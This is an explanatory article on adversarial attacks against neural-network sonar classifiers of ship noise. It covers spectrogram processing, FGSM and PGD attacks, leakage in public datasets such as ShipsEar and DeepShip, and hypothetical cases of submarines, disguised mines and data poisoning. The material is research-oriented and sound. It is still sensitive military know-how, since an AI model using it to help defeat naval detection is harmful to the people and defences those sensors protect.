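# Adversarial attacks on sonar and underwater acoustic target recognition

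## How sonar classifiers work and what it means to attack one

Sonar uses sound to detect, locate and identify objects in water. Seawater absorbs radio waves quickly, and darkness and murk shorten the range of cameras, so sound is the practical means of sensing at a distance. For most of sonar's history, a trained operator listened or watched a display and decided what had made a sound. Neural networks can now do part of that work. Underwater acoustic target recognition is the task of deciding from received underwater sound what kind of vessel or object produced or reflected it. An adversarial attack on a network that does this is an attempt to make it misclassify a target by making a small, deliberately computed change to its input.

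### Passive and active sonar

Passive sonar picks up the sound a target makes, using hydrophones (underwater microphones) on the seabed, on a cable towed behind a ship or in a floating sonobuoy. It emits no sound, so it doesn't reveal its presence.

Active sonar sends out a sound pulse and analyses the echoes. Sound travels through water at about 1,500 metres per second, so an echo that returns after two seconds comes from an object about 1.5 kilometres away. The strength of the echoes helps identify the object. Low frequencies travel further, and high frequencies show finer detail (Aubard, Madureira and colleagues, 2024, *Sonar-based Deep Learning in Underwater Robotics*). Vehicles that survey the seabed often carry side-scan sonar, which builds a detailed image of the bottom on both sides.

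Passive sonar classifiers usually take as input an image of sound, such as a spectrogram, and side-scan sonar classifiers take an image of the seabed. Both images are grids of numbers, so attacks first devised for photographs apply to them with little change to the mathematics.

### What a ship sounds like

Ship-radiated noise comes from a vessel's machinery, its propeller and the water flowing past its hull. Engines, generators and pumps turn at steady rates, and their vibration passes through the hull into the water as narrow tones. The propeller adds tones at its blade rate, which is shaft turns per second times the number of blades, and at multiples of that rate. A five-bladed propeller turning four times a second produces tones at 20 Hz, 40 Hz, 60 Hz and so on.

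At higher speeds the pressure on the blades drops so far that the water boils into small bubbles, a process called cavitation. The collapsing bubbles make a broadband hiss, which swells and fades as each blade passes through the uneven flow behind the hull. Sonar analysts measure this rhythm with a DEMON spectrum, a frequency analysis of the changes in loudness. In *An Overview on Underwater Acoustic Passive Target Recognition Based on Deep Learning*, a review led from China's Naval Submarine Academy, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2023) report that it reveals the shaft rate, blade rate and number of blades, among other things. They treat the number of blades as an especially robust clue. A captain cannot change it at sea, unlike the ship's speed or which pumps are running.

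### From hydrophone to label

In *Adversarial Attacks in Underwater Acoustic Target Recognition with Deep Learning Models*, Feng and colleagues (2023) show how a typical system processes a recording. They used two public collections of ship noise, ShipsEar and DeepShip, with 52,734 and 32,000 samples per second. They reduced both to 16,000, which preserves frequencies up to 8,000 Hz, and cut the recordings into five-second segments of 80,000 pressure values each.

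The next step is the short-time Fourier transform, which slides a short window along the signal and computes the frequencies present in each position:

$$X(m,k)=\sum_{n=0}^{N-1} w(n)\,x(n+mH)\,e^{-2\pi i kn/N}$$

Here $x$ is the signal, $w$ a function that fades the window out at its edges, $N$ the window's length in samples, $H$ the distance between successive windows, $m$ the number of the window and $k$ the number of the frequency bin. The spectrogram in decibels is

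$$S(m,k)=10\log_{10}\frac{|X(m,k)|^2}{P_{\mathrm{ref}}}$$

where $P_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a fixed reference power. Ten decibels more means ten times the power.

The length of the window determines which frequencies can be told apart. A 25-millisecond window, common in speech recognition, resolves frequencies only about 40 Hz apart, which is too coarse to separate the lines of a propeller turning four times a second. Zhang and colleagues note that at a shaft rate of 4 Hz, a segment must be longer than a quarter of a second to contain the propeller's information. The squaring in the formula also discards phase, the position of each wave within its cycle, which can help with classification. In one experiment that Zhang and colleagues review, a network given only phase was 69.19% accurate on a four-class problem, where guessing would give 25%.

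Many systems then group the frequencies into Mel bands, which get wider as frequency increases. A common formula for the scale is $\mathrm{mel}(f)=2595\log_{10}(1+f/700)$. With 128 bands between 0 and 8,000 Hz, about 45 fall below 1,000 Hz, although that region is only an eighth of the range. The scale is based on human hearing, but it also suits ship noise because it gives more bands to the low frequencies, which hold most of the information.

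Mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCC) compress the result further. The system takes the logarithm of the energy $M_j$ in each of $J$ bands and applies a cosine transform:

$$c_q=\sum_{j=1}^{J}\log_{10}(M_j)\,\cos\!\left[\frac{\pi q}{J}\left(j-\tfrac12\right)\right]$$

The first few coefficients $c_q$ describe the broad shape of the spectrum, and the later ones describe its fine ripples. Designers usually keep only the early ones.

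Feng and colleagues gave their networks a Mel spectrogram of 512 time steps by 128 bands, or 65,536 numbers. Two of the four networks were convolutional, which means they slide small filters over the grid to detect local patterns. The other two were Transformers, which cut the grid into patches and relate every patch to every other. Both kinds output a probability for each class of ship, and the class with the highest probability becomes the label.

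### The perturbation

Training a network means adjusting its weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how wrong its answers are. Classifiers usually use $L=-\ln p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the network assigns to the true class $y$. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and 0.01 gives about 4.6.

An adversarial perturbation $\delta$ is the change to the input that raises this loss as far as possible within a size limit:

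$$\delta^{*}=\underset{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}{\arg\max}\;L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)$$

In this formula, $x$ is now the network's input, for example the spectrogram, and $f_\theta$ is the network with weights $\theta$. The constraint $\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon$ means that no number in the grid may change by more than $\varepsilon$. The attack uses the gradient of the loss, as training does, but it changes the input to increase the loss instead of changing the weights to reduce it. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) does this in one step, and projected gradient descent (PGD) does it in many.

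A small change can be enough because its effects on many inputs can add up. A much simpler classifier might multiply each of the 65,536 inputs by a weight and add up the results, with all the weights equal in magnitude. If an attacker shifts every input by $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction harms the classification, all the effects add, whereas most of them cancel if the signs are random. The attacker's change therefore moves the score about 256 times (the square root of 65,536) as far as a typical random one. Real networks are not linear and the figure is only an illustration, but the example shows why good performance in ordinary sea noise is weak evidence of resistance to an attack.

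For photographs, the limit $\varepsilon$ is meant to keep changes too small for a person to notice. A sonar classifier may run with nobody watching the spectrogram, and then it matters more whether a real source could produce the change. This is hard to judge in decibels, because raising a cell of the spectrogram by 3 decibels doubles its power, so the same change takes 10,000 times as much energy in a cell that is 40 decibels louder.

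### Kinds of attack

An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong answer, whereas a targeted attack has to produce a chosen wrong class $t$, so the attacker minimises $L(f_\theta(x+\delta),t)$ instead. This matters in practice because a submarine gains nothing if the classifier mistakes it for a different submarine. Feng and colleagues tested only untargeted attacks.

In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the model and can compute the gradient of the loss directly. In a black-box attack, the attacker has only the model's outputs or a similar substitute model. The attacker can use the outputs to test many inputs and keep the changes that help, or compute a perturbation on the substitute and hope that it also works on the real model.

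A digital attack edits the data that the model receives, and can therefore raise or lower any cell of a spectrogram at will. A physical attack can change only what reaches the sensor. For passive sonar, the received signal is

$$r(t)=(h_s*s)(t)+(h_a*a)(t)+b(t)$$

where $s$ is the target's own noise, $a$ the attacker's added sound and $b$ the background. The functions $h_s$ and $h_a$ describe what the sea does to each sound on its way to the hydrophone, including transmission loss and multipath, and the asterisk (convolution) adds up the delayed and weakened copies that arrive. The attacker chooses $a$, but the hydrophone receives $h_a*a$. Adding energy at some frequency is fairly easy. Removing it with added sound requires a wave that arrives in exact opposition to the original, and that demands precise knowledge of both paths.

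### Whether navies use such classifiers

The US Navy has tested machine learning on sonar data at sea, though few details are public. In July 2026, during the Rim of the Pacific exercise near Hawaii, two MH-60R helicopters dropped sonobuoys that fed a machine-learning system called SensorMAX. According to its maker, Lockheed Martin (2026), the system helped crews identify targets and let them manage up to eight sonobuoy feeds at once, twice as many as before. When a new sound appeared, operators on the ground labelled it, retrained the model in under five minutes and sent an update to the aircraft. Lockheed Martin says the exercise proved faster and more effective detection, but its announcement gives no detection rate, error rate or comparison with an unaided crew. The performance claims in *US Navy tests AI-powered submarine hunter* (Peck, 2026) also come from the company.

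Britain's Royal Navy (2025) announced in December 2025 that its Atlantic Bastion programme would connect ships, submarines, aircraft and uncrewed vessels through AI-powered acoustic detection, with the first equipment due in the water in 2026. By April 2026 the Royal Navy (2026) had completed four months of demonstrations that included seabed acoustic sensors, towed arrays and "AI integrations". The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Atlantic Bastion* (2025) describes a first phase in which algorithms sort the data and people at a naval operations centre then analyse it further.

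Machine learning has a longer record in mine hunting. Project AMMO, a US Navy effort to develop and retrain models for uncrewed underwater vehicles, began with mine countermeasures. Axios reported its funding in *Domino snags $16.5 million AI deal amid Pentagon software push* (2025). A $99.7 million contract followed in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *US Navy signs deal with AI firm for training underwater drones*. It is meant to let such vehicles learn to recognise unfamiliar mines in days rather than months.

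Naval sonar still appears to make limited use of neural networks. A US Navy call for proposals from April 2026, reproduced in HigherGov's *Leveraging Machine Learning for Advanced Passive Sonar Tracking*, states that the tracking methods in current operational systems often fail to make full use of machine learning. It asks for at least a 10% improvement in the probability of correct classification. Three years earlier, Zhang and colleagues wrote that practical uses were few and that human expertise still mattered greatly. They judged that deep learning would have struggled with a single stretch of sound from the East China Sea in which experts picked out a distant low-frequency sonar, a merchant ship's shaft and an active sonar. There are networks to attack, but in most of these cases an attacker would have to deceive a person as well.

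### Who might attack whom

The following cases are hypothetical, but they fit the systems above.

A submarine's crew may want a seabed sensor's classifier to label their vessel as a harmless ship or as background noise. They can alter its speed and machinery, and could in principle carry or tow a sound source. They know their own vessel's noise well, but they would probably not know the classifier's weights or the sensor's exact position, and they would get no feedback on whether the attack had worked. Adding sound to confuse the classifier also makes a quiet submarine easier to detect.

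This trade-off is milder for a surface ship posing as another class, because the ship is already loud. The difficulty is that the attack has to be targeted, and the false identity has to agree with whatever radar, cameras or position reports the defender also has. Such an attacker might have better access to the model, though. The Royal Navy limited its demonstrations to commercially available systems, and a state could conceivably buy or copy a similar product and test its own ships' noise against it.

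An attacker has to disguise a mine before the survey begins. The designer can choose its shape and coating, and whoever lays it can choose the location and place other objects nearby. After that, the disguise can't change in response to the survey vehicle, so it has to work at whatever range and angle the vehicle passes. The designer can buy a side-scan sonar to test disguises, but is unlikely to have the navy's current classifier, and frequent retraining may defeat a disguise that worked against an earlier version.

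A white-box digital experiment most closely matches an attack by an intruder in the defender's computers, who could edit spectrograms directly and perhaps copy the model's weights. But someone with that much access could often delete the contact or change its label instead, so these experiments are better evidence of a model's weaknesses than of how an attacker would probably exploit them at sea.

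If operators retrain a classifier in the field on newly heard sounds, an adversary could also play sounds intended to corrupt the next version of the model. This attack, called data poisoning, is a separate problem from the perturbations defined above.

Attackers outside the defender's network have neither the navy's model nor the recordings used to train it. For passive sonar, the obvious substitute is a model trained on public recordings of ships. Most academic researchers also have to work with such models.

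## The public recordings of ship noise and what they can prove

The main public collections of ship noise are ShipsEar, DeepShip, VTUAD and QiandaoEar22. They contain recordings of merchant ships, ferries and small boats. Many published accuracy figures on them are too high because the test data come from the same recordings or the same ships as the training data. This matters for attack research because an attack exploits whatever the network has learned, including features unrelated to ships.

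### The four collections

ShipsEar, released in 2016, is the most widely used public collection of ship noise recordings. *Adversarial multi-task underwater acoustic target recognition* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2024), whose title refers to a training method and not to an attack, describes 90 recordings made on Spain's Atlantic coast between 2012 and 2014. They last from 15 seconds to 10 minutes and total about three hours. They cover 11 vessel types, from ocean liners to mussel boats, plus natural noise, and many studies merge these into five classes. The labels are unusually informative because the recording team noted the distance, water depth and wind on the spot. But the vessel was less than 50 metres away in 65 of the 90 recordings, and the water was never deeper than 20 metres. One recording is of a trawler and two are of tugs.

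DeepShip (2021) is much larger. *Mitigation of multi-path propagation artefacts in acoustic targets with adaptive cepstral filtering* (Domingos, Santos and colleagues, 2025) reports 613 recordings of 265 ships, about 47 hours of sound, from hydrophones at depths of 141 to 147 metres. Ocean Networks Canada, a public observatory, placed the hydrophones in the Strait of Georgia near Vancouver. The labels come from the Automatic Identification System (AIS), through which ships broadcast their identity, type and position by radio. DeepShip's compilers kept the sound only while a single ship was within two kilometres, and sorted it into cargo ships, passenger ships, tankers and tugs. Each class has between 10 and 13 hours of sound, but *UniqueShip* (Hashemi, Stout and colleagues, 2026) counts 133 tankers and only 17 tugs in DeepShip.

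VTUAD (2022) uses the same observatory and strait as DeepShip, and its recordings, from June to November 2017, fall within DeepShip's period, so a good result on both is weak evidence that a classifier would work anywhere else. VTUAD adds a background class and three distance settings, in which one ship is within 2, 3 or 4 kilometres of the hydrophone and no other is within 4, 5 or 6 kilometres, respectively. It has about 49 hours of sound in one-second clips. Domingos and colleagues also use an enlarged version, VTUAD v2, with 479 ships of ten types and about 116 hours of sound.

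Du and Hong (2024) recorded the *QiandaoEar22* dataset in a freshwater lake in Zhejiang, China. They hung a DigitalHyd SR-1 hydrophone 10 to 15 metres deep beside a shipping channel for five days in June 2022. Observers noted each vessel's name when it was about one kilometre away, both approaching and leaving, and later matched their notes to the loudest moment in the sound. The dataset contains nine and a half hours of vessel noise and 22 hours of background, in three-second pieces. Several vessels are often audible at once, which is more realistic than DeepShip's lone ships. Most are sightseeing boats and speedboats, but one target is an uncrewed underwater vehicle. Du and Hong used 902 pieces that contain it, about 45 minutes of sound, which are the closest thing to submarine recordings in any of the four collections.

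### What the collections leave out

None of the four collections has a class for submarines, warships or torpedoes. Du and Hong attribute this to military secrecy and the cost of experiments at sea. A collection that relies on AIS for its labels will also mostly miss submarines and warships, even if they pass the hydrophone, because a submerged submarine cannot broadcast its identity by radio and international rules exempt warships from carrying AIS.

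The recordings also come from a narrow range of waters: a shallow coast, one strait and a lake. Hashemi and colleagues' UniqueShip collection greatly increased the number of ships, with more than 2,460 hours of noise from 4,218 vessels, but the sound comes from two hydrophones in that same strait, the Strait of Georgia. Researchers cannot use these recordings to test how a classifier would behave in the deep ocean, where sound travels differently.

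Navies record their own ships but rarely share the results. *Machine Learning Ship Classifiers for Signals from Passive Sonars* (da Silva, Lovisolo and Ferreira, 2025) used recordings from the Brazilian Navy's acoustic range at Arraial do Cabo. Twelve naval vessels followed a 1,500-metre route past a hydrophone 45 metres deep. The navy also recorded them at rest with their machinery running, and some with one main engine and then with two. Public collections lack this degree of control over what the ship was doing. According to the paper, the data cannot be released because the recordings contain the navy's acoustic signatures.

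Secret data aren't necessarily better test data, though. No vessel in the Brazilian collection made more than five moving runs, and some made only one. The runs were cut into four-second pieces so that every vessel had the same number of pieces. A vessel with only one moving run can't supply separate runs for training and testing, and every run took place on the same range. Because the data are secret, outsiders can't check how much this matters.

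### How leakage raises a score

Leakage means that information from the test data reaches the network during training. With ship noise, this usually happens when the researcher cuts up the recordings.

Suppose a researcher has one five-minute recording of each of ten ships, five tugs and five cargo ships. Cutting the recordings into five-second pieces gives 60 pieces per recording, or 600 in total. The researcher shuffles the pieces and puts 480 in the training set and 120 in the test set. On average, each recording has 48 pieces in the training set and 12 in the test set. A test piece has about a 96% chance ($1-0.2^2$) of having at least one of its two neighbours in the training set.

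Neighbouring five-second pieces of a recording have the same ship at almost the same speed and distance, the same wind and the same electrical hum from the hydrophone. A network could score close to 100% by learning to tell the ten recordings apart and attach the right label to each, without learning anything that tugs have in common.

With a recording-level split, the researcher divides the recordings before cutting them into pieces. Recordings of four tugs and four cargo ships go into training, and one of each goes into the test. Training still has 480 pieces and the test 120, but a network that has only memorised recordings will now be right about half the time, as if by chance. The 120 test pieces come from only two ships, so they are much weaker evidence than 120 separate recordings would be. If the network classifies the tug as a cargo ship throughout, it gets half the test pieces wrong.

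Even this split can leak if the same ship was recorded twice. DeepShip has more than two recordings per ship on average, so Hashemi and colleagues keep all recordings of a ship together, and do the same for background noise from the same day. *The Computation of Generalized Embeddings for Underwater Acoustic Target Recognition* (2025) instead splits by date, using DeepShip recordings up to November 2017 for training and later ones for testing. That is closer to how a working system would encounter new traffic, and almost 60% of the test samples come from ships absent from the training set.

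Errors in a catalogue can undermine even a careful split of the data. In *Open-Set Vessel Re-Identification from Underwater Ship-Radiated Noise*, Tyagi (2026) compared the audio in another public collection, IARA, and found that the same passage of a ship was sometimes filed under several recording numbers. Merging the recordings of each passage reduced the test set from 115 recordings to 99 passages and lowered the rate at which his methods identified the right ship by 16 to 21 percentage points.

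Readers often can't tell which kind of split produced a published figure. *Unraveling Complex Data Diversity in Underwater Acoustic Target Recognition* (2024) reports that almost no earlier study had disclosed how it split its data into training and test sets. Even disclosed details can be worrying. Du and Hong reached 99.79% accuracy at telling vessel noise from background on QiandaoEar22, but they divided background pieces from two numbered data files among training, validation and test sets, so at least one file must have supplied more than one set.

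### How much it matters

The most useful evidence comes from studies that kept the network and data the same and changed only the split. The table gives scores out of 100. Domingos and colleagues used the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 at chance level. Hashemi and colleagues used F1, which combines precision $P$ (the share of a label's uses that are correct) and recall $R$ (the share of a class that the network finds) as $2PR/(P+R)$. The two measures aren't comparable.

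| Study | Data | Looser split | Stricter split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domingos and colleagues | DeepShip | 78.1 (parts of each recording in both sets) | 66.5 (whole recordings kept apart) |
| Domingos and colleagues | VTUAD v2 | 79.7 (parts of each recording in both sets) | 51.5 (whole recordings kept apart) |
| Hashemi and colleagues | DeepShip | 70.0 (recordings divided at random) | 56.3 (ships kept apart) |
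| Hashemi and colleagues | VTUAD, 4 km setting | 88.8 (clips divided at random) | 27.9 (ships kept apart) |
| Hashemi and colleagues | UniqueShip, five classes | 82.6 (random sampling) | 65.6 (ships kept apart) |

The third row shows that splitting the data by recording isn't enough. In the looser split, Hashemi and colleagues already kept each DeepShip recording within a single set, such as training or test. Keeping all of a ship's recordings in the same set lowered the score by almost 14 points.

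The 61-point drop on VTUAD probably exaggerates the effect of leakage. That setting contains only five tankers and nine passenger ships, so a network trained on four tankers has to recognise the fifth, and some of the drop comes from having so few examples to learn from. UniqueShip's five-class set has 3,175 vessels, and its 17-point drop is a better guide to the effect of leakage alone. Hashemi and colleagues found that doubling the number of ships added about 2.5 points of accuracy, compared with about one point for doubling the hours of sound.

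In *Towards Deployable Underwater Vessel Classification*, Soti, Sone and colleagues (2026) at Western Sydney University used a version of ShipsEar already cut into five-second clips, with 1,778 for training and 445 for testing. A small network reached a macro F1 (the average of F1 over the classes) of 0.9918. The clips lacked the information needed to trace them to their original recordings, so the team could not rule out leakage. They had also used the test clips to choose settings, which by itself inflates a score.

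One of their simpler models scored 0.9883 even though it received only 256 numbers, the average and the spread of each frequency over the five seconds. Steady machinery tones would show up in those averages, but so would the background noise level and the hydrophone's response, and it is impossible to tell from the score which of them the model used.

Soti and colleagues reached a best macro F1 of 0.7226 on DeepShip with whole recordings kept apart. The gap between this and 0.9918 can't be used to measure leakage, because the ships, classes and waters also differ. Their attempt to reproduce another team's result is stronger evidence. That team reported 95.13% accuracy on DeepShip, apparently with a recording-level split. Soti and colleagues rebuilt the experiment as closely as the description allowed and got 99.47% on the training data but 62.13% on the held-out recordings. They could not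 identify why their result differed from the reported one, because the original publication leaves out several details.

When training and test data come from separate recordings, results are usually well below the 95%-plus that many papers report. In *Guiding the underwater acoustic target recognition with interpretable contrastive learning*, Xie, Ren and Xu (2024) got 73% to 77% from standard networks on nine ShipsEar classes and 75% to 78% on DeepShip. Their own training method raised the best results to 85% and 80%. ShipsEar is barely large enough for such tests. To classify all 12 categories, Xie, Xu and colleagues had to split the only trawler recording between training and testing. They reached 80.95% on a test set of just 84 thirty-second segments.

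### Changes of distance and hydrophone

A classifier at sea would also have to cope with ships at different distances. Since low frequencies travel further, a distant ship sounds duller as well as quieter. *Acoustic Classification of Maritime Vessels using Learnable Filterbanks* (Elsborg, Vegge and Bhowmik, 2025) notes that in VTUAD's original 2022 benchmark, networks trained and tested within a single distance setting were 93% to 95% accurate. With the three settings combined, accuracy fell to 84.13%, and the network often mistook background noise for tugs.

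Elsborg and colleagues attribute the fall to weaker signals from distant ships, which fixed frequency filters handle badly. The labels may be partly responsible. In the combined data, a clip with a tug 3.9 kilometres away can be labelled as a tug and one with a tug 4.1 kilometres away as background, though no classifier could reliably tell the two apart by sound.

Their own network, CATFISH, learns its filters from the data and reached 96.63% on the combined set. That score may be inflated, because Hashemi and colleagues report that VTUAD's published split seems to divide the one-second clips at random, which can put clips from one recording in both the training and test sets. The same problem may explain one of CATFISH's improvements. A simpler version of the network rose from 91.59% to 96.32% when it received readings of the water's temperature, salinity and similar properties. The authors'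 explanation is that the readings help the network allow for changes in how sound travels. But the readings also drift from day to day, so the network could be using them to identify the day a clip was recorded. A test on ships and days absent from the training data would settle whether the improvement is real.

A change of hydrophone seems to be harder still. Tyagi trained a network on IARA and ShipsEar to turn a recording into a fingerprint, a list of 512 numbers that should be similar for two recordings of the same ship. For IARA ships outside the training set, the correct ship came first in 25% of 96 searches. For seven ships recorded by Ocean Networks Canada, also outside the training set, the correct ship came first in one of 17 searches. The probability that a matching pair of these Canadian recordings scored higher than a mismatched pair was 0.527, where guessing would give 0.5. Further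 training on 90 other ships from the Canadian hydrophones raised this only to 0.551.

Seventeen searches are too few to rule out a modest ability. Identifying an individual ship is also harder than naming its type, so the result doesn't prove that a tug classifier would fail in the same way. An automated method that matches machinery tones did little better, at 0.599, so the difficulty isn't limited to neural networks. Tyagi thinks the main problem is that too few ships were recorded on several occasions. Of the 90 additional ships, 82 had only one recording.

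His ShipsEar result bears more directly on attacks. The fingerprints seemed to work well on ShipsEar when he searched ShipsEar and IARA recordings together, scoring 0.857 on the same scale, but the score fell to 0.560 when he searched ShipsEar alone. The network had mostly recognised which collection a recording came from, even though Tyagi had randomly altered the tone of the training sounds to stop it from relying on the recording equipment.

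### What this means for attack experiments

Suppose that in DeepShip, one of the two collections Feng and colleagues used, the tugs happened to pass on windier days than the cargo ships. A network could then tell them apart by the level of wind noise. The attacker's gradient would point to the parts of the spectrogram that contain wind noise, and a small change there would flip the label. This would count as a successful attack on a ship classifier in the experiment, but a real tug's crew could make little use of it because they cannot control the wind at the defender's hydrophone.

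The resulting error could go in either direction, so we can't correct for leakage just by assuming that real classifiers are a bit more robust than measured, or a bit less. A network that relies on faint traces of the recording equipment may be easier to fool than one that has learned propeller rhythms. But a leaked test clip closely resembles training clips, so the network may label it with high confidence, and an attacker may need to change it more than a clip of an unfamiliar ship.

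If a researcher tests a black-box attack using a substitute and a target model both trained on DeepShip, both models may have learned the same quirks of its hydrophones. A perturbation could then work on both for that reason alone. A navy's classifier, trained on recordings from other equipment in other waters, wouldn't share those quirks.

The number of errors an attack adds also depends on the classifier's accuracy before the attack. When the training and test recordings came from different ships, the DeepShip network of Hashemi and colleagues classified about 59% of clips correctly with no attacker present. In an experiment that starts at 95% accuracy, many of the errors counted as the attack's effect would have occurred anyway with an unfamiliar ship.

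These experiments still have some value despite the leakage. If a tiny computed change flips a network's answer and random noise of the same size does not, the network has a real weakness, whatever cues it relies on. The public data cannot establish how large a change would be needed against a naval system. They also contain no submarines, so they cannot be used to test whether one could pass as a trawler.

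Researchers could use the existing recordings to train the same network twice, once with clips split at random between the training and test sets and once with all of a ship's clips kept in the same set, and compare how large a perturbation each version withstands. They could also check whether the perturbation falls on the ship's machinery and propeller tones or on the background noise between them. If it falls mainly on the background, the attack probably exploits a weakness in the recordings.

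## Attacks that alter the spectrogram of ship noise

The easiest way to attack a ship classifier in an experiment is to edit the spectrogram it receives. Feng and colleagues did this in 2023 with two methods developed on photographs. The accuracy of four networks on ShipsEar segments fell from over 90% to below 25%. This early result is good evidence that such networks are fragile. There is much weaker support for the paper's claims that the changes are inaudible and that certain design choices make a network more robust.

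### One step or many

Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced FGSM, the one-step method, in 2014. It treats the loss as a straight line near the input. If $g_i$ is the gradient of the loss for cell $i$ of the spectrogram, then

$$L(x+\delta)\approx L(x)+\sum_i g_i\,\delta_i$$

The sum is largest when every cell changes by the full limit $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its gradient:

$$x_{\mathrm{adv}}=x+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x),y)\big)$$

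Suppose a spectrogram has two time steps and two frequency bands, and the classifier chooses between tug and cargo ship. The classifier multiplies each cell by a weight and adds the results to get a score $z$. The probability of a tug is $p=1/(1+e^{-z})$. If the ship is a tug, the gradient of the loss with respect to each cell is $-(1-p)$ times the cell's weight. The table shows one step with $\varepsilon=0.06$.

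| Cell | Value | Weight | Gradient | New value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First time step, low band | 0.40 | 2 | −0.90 | 0.34 |
| First time step, high band | 0.10 | −3 | 1.35 | 0.16 |
| Second time step, low band | −0.20 | 1 | −0.45 | −0.26 |
| Second time step, high band | 0.05 | −2 | 0.90 | 0.11 |

The score starts at 0.2, so the classifier gives "tug" a probability of 0.55, and the loss is 0.60. After the step, the score is −0.28, the probability of "tug" is 0.43 and the loss is 0.84, so the label changes to "cargo ship". Only four of the 16 ways to move the four cells up or down by 0.06 would have changed the label.

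Designers usually rescale the values in such a grid to have a mean of zero and a fixed standard deviation, so they are no longer in decibels. If the original levels had a standard deviation of 10 decibels and the rescaled ones have a standard deviation of 1, raising a value by 0.06 adds 0.6 decibels, or about 15% more power.

PGD, which Aleksander Madry and colleagues made a standard test in 2017, takes smaller steps of size $\alpha$:

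$$x^{(k+1)}=\Pi_{[x-\varepsilon,\,x+\varepsilon]}\Big(x^{(k)}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla L(f_\theta(x^{(k)}),y)\big)\Big)$$

If a step takes a cell past the limit, the projection $\Pi$ moves it back to the limit. With $\alpha=0.02$ and a limit of 0.06, the first cell in the table would go from 0.40 to 0.38, 0.36 and then 0.34. A fourth step would take it to 0.32, and the projection would return it to 0.34. The attack usually starts from a random point within the limit.

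In this example, PGD reaches the same point as FGSM because the weights are fixed and the signs of the gradient never change. In a real network, the gradient changes as the input moves, and one long step can overshoot. PGD recalculates the direction at each step, so it usually does more damage within the same limit, but it needs one gradient calculation per step.

### An earlier attack on whale-call classifiers

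Kurtin and Yu, two Texas high-school students, attacked an underwater sound classifier in a similar way two years before Feng and colleagues. Their paper, *Adversarial attacks and defenses on neural network whale classifiers* (2021), used 30,000 labelled two-second clips from buoys that listen for North Atlantic right whales. They trained AlexNet, a 2012 image network, to detect whale calls in spectrograms of the clips. It classified 92.52% of 6,000 test clips correctly and found 87.40% of the calls. A network that always answered "no whale" would have been right about 80% of the time, because most clips contained no call.

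The study tested FGSM and two methods that look for the smallest change that causes an error. The Carlini-Wagner attack searches for this change step by step and took about 180 times as long as FGSM. DeepFool estimates where the nearest boundary between two answers lies and moves the input just across it. It took about nine times as long as FGSM and did the most damage. Most of the attacks made the network classify most clips as "no whale", the kind of error that would help a vessel hide.

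Kurtin and Yu also tried two black-box attacks. One, called Square, changes square patches of the spectrogram and checks whether the network's confidence drops, up to 7,500 times per clip. A ship's crew couldn't do this against a sensor whose output they can't see. For the other, which they named Bloodhound, they ran 54,503 unlabelled clips through the target network, trained a substitute on its outputs and attacked the substitute.

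Large FGSM steps computed on the substitute also fooled the target, though less often than a direct attack. DeepFool worked very well on the substitute but had no effect on the target, because its changes only just cross the substitute's decision boundary and the target's boundary is evidently elsewhere. An attacker without access to the target model may therefore need a much larger change than the minimum reported in white-box experiments.

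The students also tested two defences. Blurring every spectrogram lowered accuracy on unaltered clips by at most about 1%, and training on attacked examples lowered it by up to 6%. With both defences, accuracy was still 86% under the strongest attacks. The students did not produce any audio, and they named attacks on the raw audio as future work.

### Four networks and two collections of ship noise

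Feng and colleagues describe their study as the first to attack underwater target classifiers in this way. They attacked two convolutional networks, ResNet18 and DenseNet169, and two Transformers. The Transformers were the Spectrogram Transformer Model (STM), which has a standard design, and UATRT, a modified version that Feng had helped to develop.

They used 1,440 segments (about two hours) from ShipsEar, covering four classes of vessel and one of background noise, and 10,000 segments (about 14 hours) from DeepShip. They trained on 70% of the segments and tested on the rest, 433 from ShipsEar and 3,000 from DeepShip. They trained each network five times but attacked only the most accurate version, so the results don't show how much robustness varies between training runs.

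The attacks were white-box, with step sizes up to 0.06. Without an attack, all four networks had accuracy above 90% on ShipsEar and above 78% on DeepShip. At a step size of 0.06, their accuracy fell below 25% on ShipsEar and below 20% on DeepShip. PGD reduced the accuracy of ResNet18, DenseNet169 and UATRT to nearly 0% on DeepShip. The table gives each network's accuracy on ShipsEar in per cent and the standard deviation to which Feng and colleagues scaled its input.

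| Network | Input scaled to | FGSM 0.01 | FGSM 0.02 | FGSM 0.06 | PGD 0.01 | PGD 0.02 | PGD 0.06 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 1 | 84.5 | 62.4 | 13.2 | 83.8 | 53.6 | 6.9 |
| DenseNet169 | 1 | 67.9 | 36.3 | 5.5 | 53.1 | 12.0 | 2.8 |
| STM | 0.5 | 31.6 | 24.9 | 20.1 | 23.3 | 21.2 | 18.7 |
| UATRT | 0.5 | 15.9 | 0.5 | 0 | 8.1 | 0 | 0 |

The paper gives neither the number of PGD steps nor the overall limit, so nobody could repeat that attack exactly.

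Feng and colleagues conclude that STM resists large perturbations best, because its accuracy levels off at about 20% while the others' keeps falling. But the five classes are nearly equal in size, so a network that gave the same answer for every segment would score between 18% and 22%. At 20%, STM is therefore no more useful to a sonar operator than UATRT at zero. Its accuracy may have levelled off only because the attack could no longer get a useful direction from the gradient, and a different attack might have reduced STM's accuracy to zero too.

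Many of the errors were between similar classes. On DeepShip, the attacked networks labelled many tankers as cargo ships, a mistake they also made without an attack. This lowers accuracy but would rarely matter to a navy. Some of the errors on ShipsEar would matter. At a step of 0.06, ResNet18 labelled a sample from the class of fishing boats, tugs and dredgers as background noise. The attack was untargeted, so it wasn't aimed at that particular error, and the paper doesn't report how often an attacker could cause it deliberately.

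The team used GradCAM to mark the regions of a spectrogram that contributed most to a network's classification. ResNet18 relied mainly on the frequency features of the ships, while DenseNet169 emphasised features of the background noise. The attacks shifted the marked regions. DenseNet169 may be an example of the problem described in the previous section, where an attack exploits the recording rather than the ship, but GradCAM maps are coarse and the paper shows only a few.

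### Whether anyone could hear the change

Feng and colleagues state that people cannot hear the perturbations. As evidence, they report a signal-to-noise ratio of 14 to 25 decibels on ShipsEar, where the "noise" is the perturbation. They also found that spectrograms looked almost the same up to a step of 0.06.

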